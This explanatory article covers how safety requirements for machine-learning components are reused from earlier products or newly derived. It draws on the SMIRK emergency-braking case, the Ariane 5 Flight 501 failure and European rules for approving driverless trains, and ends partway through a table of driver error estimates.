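# Reusing safety requirements from earlier products or deriving new ones for machine-learning components

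## What a safety requirement is, and two ways to obtain one

A safety requirement is a condition that a system or one of its components must meet to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, such as a car following another too closely. Engineers write these requirements for road vehicles, railways, aircraft, spacecraft and medical devices. They build the product to meet them and then assemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main standards for this work, including IEC 61508 for programmable electronics in general and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, were developed around software that people write from a specification.

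A machine-learning component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of programming it, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Anyone who puts one into a safety-related product has to decide what requirements it must meet, and there are broadly two ways to do this. They can reuse the requirements of an earlier product that was accepted, or derive new ones from the hazards of the new product and the properties of its technology. Most projects do both, sometimes within a single line of the specification.

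### From a hazard to a number for the camera

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against putting it in a real vehicle. Its radar tracks whatever is ahead and computes the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks that the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full power. The operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, is limited to easy driving on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other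 traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The team's hazard workshop identified two hazards. The car may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for one who is not there, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake. The driver has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking.

The vehicle must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" guards against missed pedestrians and the "only if" against ghost braking, so this vehicle-level requirement leads to two requirements for the pedestrian detector. It must recognise pedestrians in every valid scenario once the time to collision is under four seconds, and it must reject input that does not resemble its training data.

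Nobody can test the first of those as written, so the team quantified it. The detector must identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 m. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it may lose a pedestrian in at most one frame, and it must place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position. Under a further group of requirements, for robustness, the detector must cope with pedestrians of any size, appearance or upright pose. The 80 m range roughly matches the four seconds, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about 78 m.

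ISO 26262 prescribes the same refinement on a larger scale. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, trace it from the hazard to a top-level "safety goal", then through functional and technical requirements to requirements on hardware and software. Each step replaces a phrase that everyone understands with one that an engineer can check, and some of the meaning can be lost. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements they build it against. The SMIRK team followed the AMLAS method.

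### Carry-over and derivation

Carry-over means using a requirement from an earlier accepted product in a new one, with or without adjustment. It requires a similarity argument, which argues that the old and new products are alike enough in function, use and environment for the requirement to hold in both. Several industries have their own version of this reasoning. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) groups together the European transport principle of being "globally at least equivalent", the American medical-device test of "substantial equivalence", and the "proven in use" arguments of IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. All of them rest on the idea that the new product should be no worse than the existing one. Engineers need such arguments when a product with a service history moves to an environment its makers did not have in mind,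 as *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) points out, and this is also when the similarity is most open to question.

Derivation means working out a requirement for the new product from its hazards, its operating conditions and the properties of its technology. For a machine-learning component, the analysis this requires has two parts. The first is ordinary safety engineering, in which engineers list the hazards, judge how likely and how serious they are, choose safeguards, and write down what each safeguard must achieve. The second starts from safety-related properties, which are general qualities of an AI system that bear on safety, such as robustness or generalisation. ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive document on AI safety, lists a set of them. For robustness, Hawkins and colleagues suggest going through the ways inputs can vary because of differences within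 the population, outside influences such as weather, and the known weak points of the sensors. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) works from the top down, starting with a numerical safety objective for an aircraft function that warns the crew of "No Entry" signs near a runway and deriving the performance that the sign-reading network must deliver.

Borg and colleagues say they largely reused SMIRK's requirements from an earlier system for detecting pedestrians at crossings, although the hazard workshop and orderly refinement make the requirements look entirely derived.

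| SMIRK requirement | Where it came from | What the team did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| React when time to collision is under 4 s | An earlier braking system with the same architecture | New calculation of braking distances at different speeds |
| 93% accuracy | A worked example in the AMLAS guidance | Feasibility analysis, then system tests |
| Any upright pose | The same worked example | Restriction to upright people, which leaves out anyone sitting or lying on the road |
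| Any size or appearance | A formal inspection of the draft specification | Simulated figures of eight kinds, one of them a child |
| Reject input unlike the training data | The ghost-braking hazard | Simulated cones, cubes and other simple shapes |

The first two rows contain numbers that are not equally well supported. The four seconds was carried over, but it also has a fresh derivation, because anyone can redo the sum for a given speed and see whether the car stops in time. The 93%, however, was printed by Hawkins and colleagues as an illustration, in a document whose examples serve only to clarify. A feasibility analysis can show that a detector can reach 93%, but not that 93% is enough to keep the risk acceptable. Only the system tests provide evidence about that, and they cover one simulated road.

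### Why a trained component strains both

Conventional derivation ends in a complete specification. According to Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, the standard assumes that engineers specify each component's behaviour fully and can then verify each refinement against the level above it, so that a chain of reasoning connects the finished code to the hazard. A trained component breaks this chain. "Identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement, but no one can write out the rules for what counts as a pedestrian in an image, which would have to settle cases such as a person in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume or a life-size figure on a poster. People seem to learn such categories partly from examples, which is also why engineers use machine learning for the task.

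ISO 26262 recommends 83 software methods. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of its verification and testing methods remain usable without a specification to check against, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. For software whose inner workings a person can read, the weighted share is 50% for verification and 52% for testing. Where a specification exists but the workings are opaque, as in a neural network, it is 26% for verification and 97% for testing.

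A training set cannot replace a specification, because it covers only the cases that somebody collected, while a specification covers every input of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many. The SMIRK team, for example, generated 4,928 pedestrian scenarios from eight simulated figures. Pedestrians who cross the road do so in a straight line, at one of four speeds and one of seven angles, starting at one of ten distances. All the children are boys and all the road workers are men, because the simulator's catalogue offers no others. The network has to fill in whatever lies between these cases. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that a specification by data is always incomplete. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs, and some learning algorithms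 do not behave that way.

The examples also depend on people's labels, which can be inconsistent. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, studied how a labeller's idea of a category changes during labelling, which they called "concept evolution". They had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts agreed with their own earlier labels 81.7% of the time, according to Amershi's (2016) slides, *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (later authors usually quote 81%). The change was statistically significant for six of the nine. Letting people sort doubtful cases into groups and tag them made the labels more consistent.

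The 81% figure comes from labelling web pages, so it can't be applied exactly to road images, but it shows that experts can change their own definition within a month, even without time pressure or rain on a camera lens. SMIRK avoids this problem because its simulator records where it places each figure. A detector trained on real footage lacks this advantage, and label quality directly affects its measured performance. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when specialists settled their labelling disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote.

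Machine learning also makes it harder to carry over an earlier requirement, but for different reasons. With conventional software, engineers can argue that two products are similar because they run the same code, or the same code with a listed set of changes. That argument is weaker for trained components. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different result even from the same data, and that two such results may behave alike but differ greatly in structure, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. The older requirement may also have relied on an unwritten assumption that a driver or clinician would interpret a vague threshold on the spot. When a trained component takes over that judgement, the designers have to interpret the threshold in advance, without guidance from the inherited requirement.

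The usual response to the missing specification is to write a partial one, which states some properties that correct behaviour must have without fully defining it. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Engineers can build such a rule into the training, check the trained model against it, or use it in operation to discard false detections. SMIRK contains a similar rule that pedestrians do not fly. These rules take little effort and help against ghost braking. They don't help when the detector fails to notice a pedestrian, and a badly chosen rule could cause a new miss, for example by rejecting a person on stilts.

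Partial specifications can cover much more than height limits. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives them a general form: for every input that satisfies a set of assumptions *A* about the environment, the output must satisfy a set of guarantees *G*. To write "detect a pedestrian in the road" in that form, someone has to specify which features define a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many wrong frames in a row the car can tolerate. The guarantees may allow errors within limits. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, survey the field and regard partial specification as the workable approach, but find no settled way to tell when a partial specification is sufficient. They expect monitoring in operation to cover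 what it leaves out.

### Three kinds of development uncertainty

Development uncertainty is the doubt engineers have while they are still developing a product. Dividing it into types is helpful because a measure that removes one type may leave another. Authors divide it differently. The National Academies report separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data and shrinks with more, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or from things no sensor can detect, such as whatever is behind a parked van. This distinction is useful for sorting a model's errors, but it doesn't address whether the model's requirements were right.

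In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) start from failures instead. They searched a simulator for scenes in which a car with a learned pedestrian detector does not brake as it should, and found some with children, some with people crossing from left to right, and some in bad weather. They attribute each failure to one of three causes: incomplete assumptions about the environment, a poor requirement, or a specification that does not satisfy the requirement. A failure in extreme fog, for instance, may only mean that nobody had stated whether the car should drive in fog at all.

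AMLAS implies a convenient way to divide uncertainty in the seven cases that follow. Hawkins and colleagues build their safety argument from a claim that the requirements are valid and a separate claim that the model satisfies them, and they mark the points where the argument needs added confidence in the data and the training process. These three concerns can easily be read as kinds of uncertainty, although Hawkins and colleagues do not call them that.

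The first kind of doubt is whether the requirements are right and complete. SMIRK's requirements have a small gap. Its ODD allows pedestrians to move at up to 15 km/h in any direction, so a pedestrian running straight at a car doing 70 km/h is four seconds from collision at about 94 m, but the 93% figure applies only within 80 m. The gap is probably harmless because the car needs far less than 80 m to stop, but the requirements do not address it, and testing the detector against them would not reveal it.

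Another doubt is whether the trained component meets its requirements. The engineer has a stated figure and a set of test images, so the work is mostly measurement. More data, better training and a redundant second detector all help.

The evidence may still not be strong enough to support either conclusion. Burton explains that good test results do not settle this, because a failure rate depends on how often each kind of situation occurs. Nobody knows that distribution exactly for open roads, so any measured rate only approximates the rate in service. For novel situations, according to the National Academies report, the estimates hold only if the novelties that engineers tested resemble the ones still to come, and nobody can check that before deployment.

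### What failure-free operation can show

Arguments from an earlier product often lean on its record: so many hours in service and no failure. There is a simple bound on how much such a record proves. Suppose a product fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then $e^{-\lambda T}$, which shrinks as λ grows. Now take the rate at which a clean record would have had a probability of only 1 − *c*. Any higher rate would make the record less likely still, so the observer can say, with confidence *c*, that

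$$\lambda < \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-c)\right)}{T}.$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is ln 20, or about 3. Showing a rate below one failure per million hours therefore takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or about 4.6 million at 99% confidence. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces these figures from an annex to IEC 61508. Three million hours is one unit running continuously for 342 years, or a thousand cars each driving two hours a day for about four years.

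By this measure, some accepted rules of thumb look lenient. Schäbe and Braband quote the railway standard EN 50129, which recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience for the two highest safety levels. A million hours without a failure supports a claim of at most three failures per million hours at 95% confidence. The lower of those two levels, as IEC 61508 defines it, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, which is thirty times stricter. The operating hours alone are therefore not enough to support the claim, though EN 50129 also calls for a safety analysis and a record of changes.

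The bound also assumes that the product and its conditions stay the same, so that the chance of failure in the next hour equals the chance in every earlier hour. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think this assumption rarely holds for software. They give the example of a program that mishandles leap days. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without trouble and failed on 29 February 2020. They insist that a result holds only for the same version on the same hardware with an identical pattern of use, and that any change restarts the count of hours unless someone can justify keeping the old data. IEC 61508 allows the method, in an annex that Schäbe and Braband call controversial, but the aviation software standard DO-178C does not accept software failure rates of this sort.

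Defenders of the method reply that a deterministic program can still fail at random moments, because nobody knows when an input that triggers a failure will arrive. That reply is fairly convincing for a camera-based detector, since its inputs come from the street. The argument then depends on both the street and the detector staying the same. A manufacturer that retrains its detector every three months would need about 16,500 cars, each driven two hours a day, to collect three million hours on any one version.

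An old operating record can still provide some evidence when conditions change. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* gives a bound for cases where the mix of situations in testing differs from the mix in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has driven through a winter and ask how much that record supports a safety claim about summer driving, in the same city and with the same software. The claim is that the probability of failure is below one in a thousand per scenario. Their assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The method calculates confidence in the claim using the least favourable prior belief compatible with the assessor's few stated judgements. After 200 failure-free summer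 scenarios, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the previous winter raises it to 89.9%.

Here, 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones. That saving is modest, and it levels off as the winter record grows. It also depends heavily on the 90%, which is a judgement. The drop from 14% to 9% supports "no worse", but the 90% can't be calculated from it. The car in the example also keeps the same software throughout. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself, such as a software update, to future work.

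## Ariane 5: a requirement inherited from an earlier rocket

The designers of the European rocket Ariane 5 kept the inertial reference system from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The software stayed almost the same, but the conditions it operated in changed. The uncrewed rocket first flew on 4 June 1996, as Flight 501, and broke up about 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the loss at 1.9 billion French francs, about $370 million, and the delay to the programme at a year.

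The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed an inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presented the board's findings about six weeks after the launch. Searchers had found both reference units near the pad, and the board had the contents of their memories. Simulations also reproduced the failure, so few dispute the sequence of events. The argument since then has been about which event to call the cause.

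### From the countdown to the break-up

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems to measure the rocket's attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran as a backup. Each had laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that turned the sensor readings into angles and velocities. The main on-board computer used the results to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles.

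Before launch, a unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This alignment takes 45 minutes or more and only makes sense while the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, however, the function kept running after lift-off so that a countdown stopped in its last seconds could restart quickly, within a short launch window. It covered stops between minus nine seconds, when the units switched to flight mode, and minus five seconds, when the launcher began operations that take several hours to reset. The designers kept alignment running for 50 seconds from the start of flight mode because the ground equipment needed that long to take back full control. Ariane 4 used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

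Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The 50-second period extended well into the flight.

| Seconds from the ignition command | Event on Flight 501 |
|---|---|
| −3 | The reference units enter flight mode and the 50 seconds begin |
| about 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit stops |
| about 36.75 | The active unit stops |
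| 39 | The rocket breaks up |
| 47 | The alignment function would have ended |

While it ran, the alignment software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the horizontal velocity the unit measured. Ariane 5 accelerated hard and followed a different early trajectory from Ariane 4, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. The software converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value passed that limit. The conversion failed and raised an exception, a signal that a program cannot complete an operation. The software had no code to handle an exception from this conversion.

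The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure on the data bus, storing the circumstances in memory and shutting down its processor. The backup did this first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later because it was running the same code and measuring the same motion. This left the main computer with no working unit to switch to. It also treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned until it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters tore away from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

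The shutdown rule is sensible if the only expected failures are random hardware faults, since a fault in one unit does not make a fault in the other much more likely. Lions traces the rule to the Ariane programme's habit of addressing only such faults. Because this fault was in the design, the rule switched off two healthy units within a tenth of a second. They could not be restarted because attitude is too hard to recalculate in flight.

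### What came across with the unit

Ariane 5 inherited three things from Ariane 4: a requirement, an assumption about a range of values, and a belief that the unit needed no testing on the new trajectory. A similarity argument should examine all three, but some would have been easier to catch than others.

The requirement to keep aligning after lift-off is the easiest to recognise as obsolete. It served a particular countdown, so anyone who knew its purpose and compared the two rockets' countdowns could see that it was no longer needed. Switching the function off at lift-off would have saved the flight. However, Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, quotes Colin O'Halloran, a member of the inquiry board, who doubted that the engineers could have known early in the programme that the function was redundant, since later design decisions may have made it so. A reviewer could therefore have been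 right to accept the requirement when the project adopted the unit, and someone needed to check it again after the new countdown was settled. Even then, a reviewer might have judged the function useless but harmless and left it in.

The assumption about horizontal bias was harder to find. The software's developers had analysed every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because each check adds to the computer's workload, which they aimed to keep to at most 80%. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in this reasoning, and concluded that nobody had fully understood what values horizontal bias might reach after lift-off. Ariane 5 inherited the developers' conclusion from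 Ariane 4, where it was true because horizontal bias could not reach the limit, although the argument for it was thin.

Everyone involved knew that the two rockets flew differently, but a reviewer could not see why the difference mattered without also knowing that a number that grows with horizontal velocity had a 16-bit limit. The source code included no reason for leaving the variable unprotected, the volume of documents hid the decision from outside reviewers, and the unit's specification listed no restrictions on its use. A similarity check that compared only functions and written requirements would probably have missed the problem.

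Comparing the inputs expected on Ariane 5 with those the software had received on Ariane 4 would have worked better. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Mentre (2015) raised the Ariane case with Ladkin as a possible counterexample to a proposed revision of the IEC 61508 annex on operating records. Ladkin (2015) replied in the same thread that the revision clearly covers the case, because Flight 501 produced inputs that the software had never received on Ariane 4. He said the condition is also in the existing annex, but "well hidden". The comparison works even if nobody suspects the 16-bit limit, but it requires predicted inputs for the new rocket, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

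That agreement also affected the testing. The supplier rigorously tested the unit under environmental conditions beyond those it expected on Ariane 5, but never tested it against the new countdown and trajectory. A ground test using simulated accelerometer signals and a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation was feasible and would have exposed the fault.

The simulations of the complete flight were a second opportunity. The project first planned to use the real reference units, fed with artificial signals, but replaced them with software models in 1992. It reasoned that the units should already count as fully qualified, that the test electronics could not reproduce their precision, that only a model can simulate failures, and that the units worked in 1-millisecond steps while the simulation used 6-millisecond steps. Lions accepts these arguments as technically valid. He still sees a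 definite risk in treating the unit as validated by its own qualification tests or by its use on Ariane 4, because a system test should also show whether the whole system works in its new application.

The Ariane 5 programme inherited the code but made its own decision to skip these tests. That decision still relied on trust inherited from the earlier rocket. In effect, it was an unwritten similarity argument that the earlier acceptance still held because the unit was the same. Writing the argument out would have meant comparing the two rockets' environments, and it fails because those environments differed.

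Reuse reduced engineers' doubt about whether the unit met its specification. The supplier had built what the specification required, including the shutdown. But reuse did not settle whether the specification suited Ariane 5, and the unit's good record on Ariane 4 made that question easy to overlook. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have helped, because on that rocket's trajectory the horizontal bias could not come close enough to the limit to reveal the problem.

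### The case for keeping old software

The board presumed that the project kept the alignment function because the team thought it unwise to change working software unless necessary. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson compares five losses and calls that philosophy well founded, because people often introduce errors when they change software, particularly software they did not write. In one of her cases, controllers lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO for four months in 1998 after errors in modified ground procedures.

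Adapting old software can also introduce errors. The developers of the Mars Climate Orbiter reused software from an earlier Mars mission but had to replace an equation because the new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size. The old equation included a unit-conversion factor of 4.45 that was not clearly marked, and the developers left it out of the new equation. According to Leveson, managers accepted the argument that the software was "just like" the earlier mission's and did not look into the details.

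None of the inquiry board's 14 recommendations rules out reuse. The board asks the programme to switch off alignment immediately after lift-off and to run only necessary software in flight. Specifications and test requirements should include trajectory data. Reviewers should be told of every restriction on the use of a piece of equipment, and the project should identify and check the implicit assumptions in its code. Before any mission, the project should run complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible. A careful similarity argument would need most of these measures.

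The repair to the alignment function itself was small. Le Lann reports in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that Flights 502 and 503 succeeded with the function disabled after lift-off. Removing one function and leaving the rest of a working system alone was therefore realistic, but someone first had to ask what the function was for.

Leveson doesn't think testing is enough and wants a safety analysis of reused software in its new system, which she notes is practical only if the software contains no unnecessary features. She also argues that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. That seems too strong as a general rule, since an old record can provide a little evidence when someone can bound the difference between the two environments, as with the winter and summer driving. It does hold for horizontal bias, where nobody had tried to establish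 such a bound.

### Requirements, design or testing?

The board formally concluded that the cause was "specification and design errors in the software" of the reference system. It blamed inadequate analysis and testing for the failure to find them in time.

Le Lann rejects the emphasis on software. He argues that the programmers correctly implemented the conversion they had to write. Physics determines how large horizontal bias can become, and the engineers responsible for the whole rocket should have supplied the range. If a hardware chip with the same limit had done the conversion, the rocket would have failed in the same way, and he suspects that the board would then have called it a hardware design error. He also faults the system's design, because duplicating a unit doesn't protect against a mistake that both copies share. In his later note, he says the single cause was that nobody established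 whether Ariane 5 needed alignment after lift-off, which only its own engineers could know.

In *Put it in the contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) call the failure a "reuse specification error". They advocate Design by Contract, a method that gives each software routine a precise statement of the conditions its inputs must meet. If the conversion's limit had been stated this way, they think, the team checking the software would probably have noticed that Ariane 5 violated it. They consider the original analysis correct for Ariane 4 and don't blame the testers much, since no project can test everything.

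Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts that the written limit would have helped. The developers considered an overflow improbable and might not have written the condition. The check that Jézéquel and Meyer print would also have come too late, because it takes an integer as its input and the failure occurred while the software was producing that integer, though this is easy to correct. His more serious objection is that the supplier's reviewers did not have the Ariane 5 flight profile, so they could have read the limit without knowing that the rocket would exceed it. He prefers an integrated system test, which would have exposed the fault in the existing code. For this accident his argument is stronger, because the test did not depend on anyone suspecting horizontal bias. The written limit would still have been worth having, and the board itself wanted restrictions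 on use made explicit.

In *Ariane 5*, Nuseibeh (1997) accepts the programming, design, requirements, testing and management explanations of the failure, and adds poor risk management. He argues that leaving the variable unprotected was the correct decision when the developers made it but became wrong when the requirements changed, and that nobody reviewed it. "Correct" is too strong, since the board found that nobody had properly analysed the variable's possible values. His wider point still holds, because even a well-supported decision would have needed review once the trajectory changed.

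The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause, since the flight would have survived if the function had been off or the variable protected. However, the requirements explain the most, because the continued alignment, the missing trajectory and the shutdown rule were all matters of specification. Flawless programming to that specification would not have changed them.

Accounts differ on whether the software was reused. Lions describes the unit as practically the same as one then flying on Ariane 4, particularly in its software. Ladkin, citing a paper by O'Halloran, replies that the original Ariane 4 unit used mechanical gyroscopes and assembly code, and that engineers later rebuilt it with laser gyroscopes and rewrote the software in the language Ada. O'Halloran describes what carried over as "a more subtle 're-use' of the old requirements". The two accounts are compatible if the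 rebuilt unit flew on Ariane 4 first. According to Ladkin, the board's best guess was that the calculation that overflowed had been meant for the mechanical gyroscopes. If so, it had already lost its purpose on Ariane 4 when laser gyroscopes replaced them, but the requirement remained and became dangerous on Ariane 5.

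## Driverless trains: European rules that accept either an earlier system or a new risk estimate

The Ariane 5 project never wrote down why the earlier acceptance of its reference units should still hold. European railway law requires companies to put that kind of argument in writing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), usually called the Common Safety Method, applies when a company makes a significant change to a railway. The company must identify the hazards, show that each risk is acceptable, and have an independent body assess the work. It can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. The company chooses which method to use, and the assessor may not impose one.

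*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) treats the method as central to approving driverless trains on main lines. Driverless metros have run for years on tracks kept clear by barriers, but a main-line train may meet a fallen tree, a car or a person. The industry expects to need machine learning to detect these obstacles.

### What each principle demands

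A code of practice must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway sector. If it isn't widely recognised, the company has to justify it to the assessor. If the code controls the hazard, the company doesn't have to analyse that risk any further.

The comparison is a legal form of carry-over. The older system, called a reference system, has to meet four conditions:

- Experience in use has already proved its safety level acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval today.
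- Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
- It runs under similar operational conditions.
- It runs under similar environmental conditions.

If the reference system meets these conditions, the company may treat the risks it covers as acceptable and take requirements from its safety analyses or safety records. The company may also limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference system is relevant and listing where the new system deviates from it. This saves a lot of work, but a hazard from the new technology gets attention only if somebody recognises it as a deviation. On Ariane 5, the developers knew that the trajectory was different but had not worked out why it mattered.

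Where the new system deviates from the reference system, the company must show that it is at least as safe, using a second reference system or either of the other two principles. If it can't, it must add safety measures for the deviations. A partial match therefore means deriving requirements for the parts that differ.

Explicit estimation is for hazards that neither of the other principles covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added harmonised design targets for failures of a technical system's functions. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). For an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the limit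 is once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). "Directly" means that nothing else has to fail first. The targets cover electrical, electronic and programmable systems, but not purely mechanical ones. A company may use a looser target if barriers outside the system provide the remaining risk reduction, or if it can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall.

Besides meeting the numerical target, the company must control systematic failures, which recur under particular inputs or conditions, by following processes defined in acknowledged standards. A learned detector's misses are mostly systematic. It might overlook every dark figure against a dark embankment, however reliable its hardware is. An average rate per hour therefore describes its failures poorly, and much of the safety argument has to depend on the processes.

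For machine learning on railways, those processes hardly exist yet. The German research project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, collected more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources that might help. In Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write that there was too little experience with most of them to make clear recommendations for a given safety integrity level (SIL), the grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be. They add that the railway software standard EN 50716 expressly recommends against using AI. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, interpret the same standard as mentioning AI without giving guidance. Under either interpretation, a company can't rely on a code of practice for the detector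 as a whole.

### Can a person be a reference system?

Thomas and Conrad also rule out the metro as a general reference, because its protected track means it doesn't meet the condition on environment. Braband's *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation* describes ATO-Risk, a German government project on risk acceptance for automated trains. The article concludes that many hazards would probably need an explicit analysis, since there were neither codes nor reference systems for them.

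Tagiew and Balaji disagree, because the driver already watches the track. They work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, though their paper is not an official position. The regulation defines a reference system as one that has proved acceptably safe in service, and they see no reason why this can't be a person. The wording gives them some support. The regulation excludes human operators from its definition of a "technical system", but it defines a reference system using the broader word "system", which also covers operational and organisational parts of the railway.

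Tagiew and Balaji would compare driver and machine one function at a time, such as detecting an object or deciding what kind of obstacle it is, and do not claim that a camera replaces the whole driver. About 69% of a driver's tasks involve visual perception. The outputs are easy to match, since driver and machine both brake or sound the horn. For the inputs, they report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the human eye. Other sensors would count as a deviation, and the company would then have to show equal safety in another way, which they point out would also require someone to measure drivers. This would probably affect safe.trAIn, whose design also uses laser scanners.

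The proposal usefully gives developers a target that does not depend on the technology, and it requires a new train to be no worse than the trains people already accept. Its weak point is the condition "proven in use". Decades of service have proved the acceptability of a whole railway, with drivers, signals, level-crossing barriers and few obstacles. That record could be good even if drivers rarely managed to stop in time, and the data suggest that they rarely do.

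### How well drivers see obstacles

The largest open set of measurements comes from ATO-Sense, a project that tested 43 qualified drivers in two German simulators. A group at the Technical University of Berlin recorded 287 decisions by 18 drivers, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) recorded 424 by 25. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 cm wide, appeared on or near a straight track when the train was about 800 m away. Drivers had to sound the horn as soon as they saw one. The train ran at 40, 100 or 160 km/h, with different train protection systems or with none. The experimenters recorded the reaction time, the distance to the cube and the time left before the train would reach it.

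The 711 decisions are spread over 35 combinations of conditions, with only 15 to 25 in each. The two simulators also showed the cubes at different apparent sizes. A real 90 cm cube at 800 m spans about 3.9 minutes of arc. The simulated cube spanned 3.8 in Berlin but 6.7 at DLR, where it looked as large as a real cube at about 460 m. Pooling results from the two simulators would mix an easier task with a harder one.

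The drivers also knew that cubes would appear, on some routes about every four kilometres, and that they would not have to brake. A driver in service may go for months without seeing anything dangerous. The measured reaction times therefore come from alert drivers and are probably shorter than those in normal service. Neither the project report nor the cleaned data includes the number of cubes that drivers missed, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to set a limit on missed obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji suggest recovering this number from the raw recordings or running new experiments.

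Older studies give very different distances at which train drivers detect obstacles. In German field experiments, drivers detected a person by day at a median distance of 240 m, or 400 m if the person wore a safety jacket. At night the median was under 60 m, with or without the jacket. Russian field tests found a mean of 323 m for an adult-sized target and 186 m for a child-sized one. Japanese accident statistics give medians of 60 m for a tree and 30 m for a fallen rock. The field tests probably overstate ordinary performance because the drivers were expecting to see something, while accident records understate it because they leave out obstacles that drivers saw early enough to avoid.

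Even if the driver reacts instantly, a train braking at a steady 1 m/s² can stop within 240 m only from speeds below about 79 km/h. From 160 km/h it needs almost a kilometre. Given these distances, it is not surprising that drivers could avoid only 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and 12% across all conditions. These figures come from an analysis by Lahneche and colleagues of accidents in one European region from 2022 to 2024, cited by Tagiew and Balaji.

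Estimates of the driver's error rate look quite different:

| What the figure describes | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's probability of error | 1% | Hinzen's 1993 study of human error on railways, which Meller and colleagues use |
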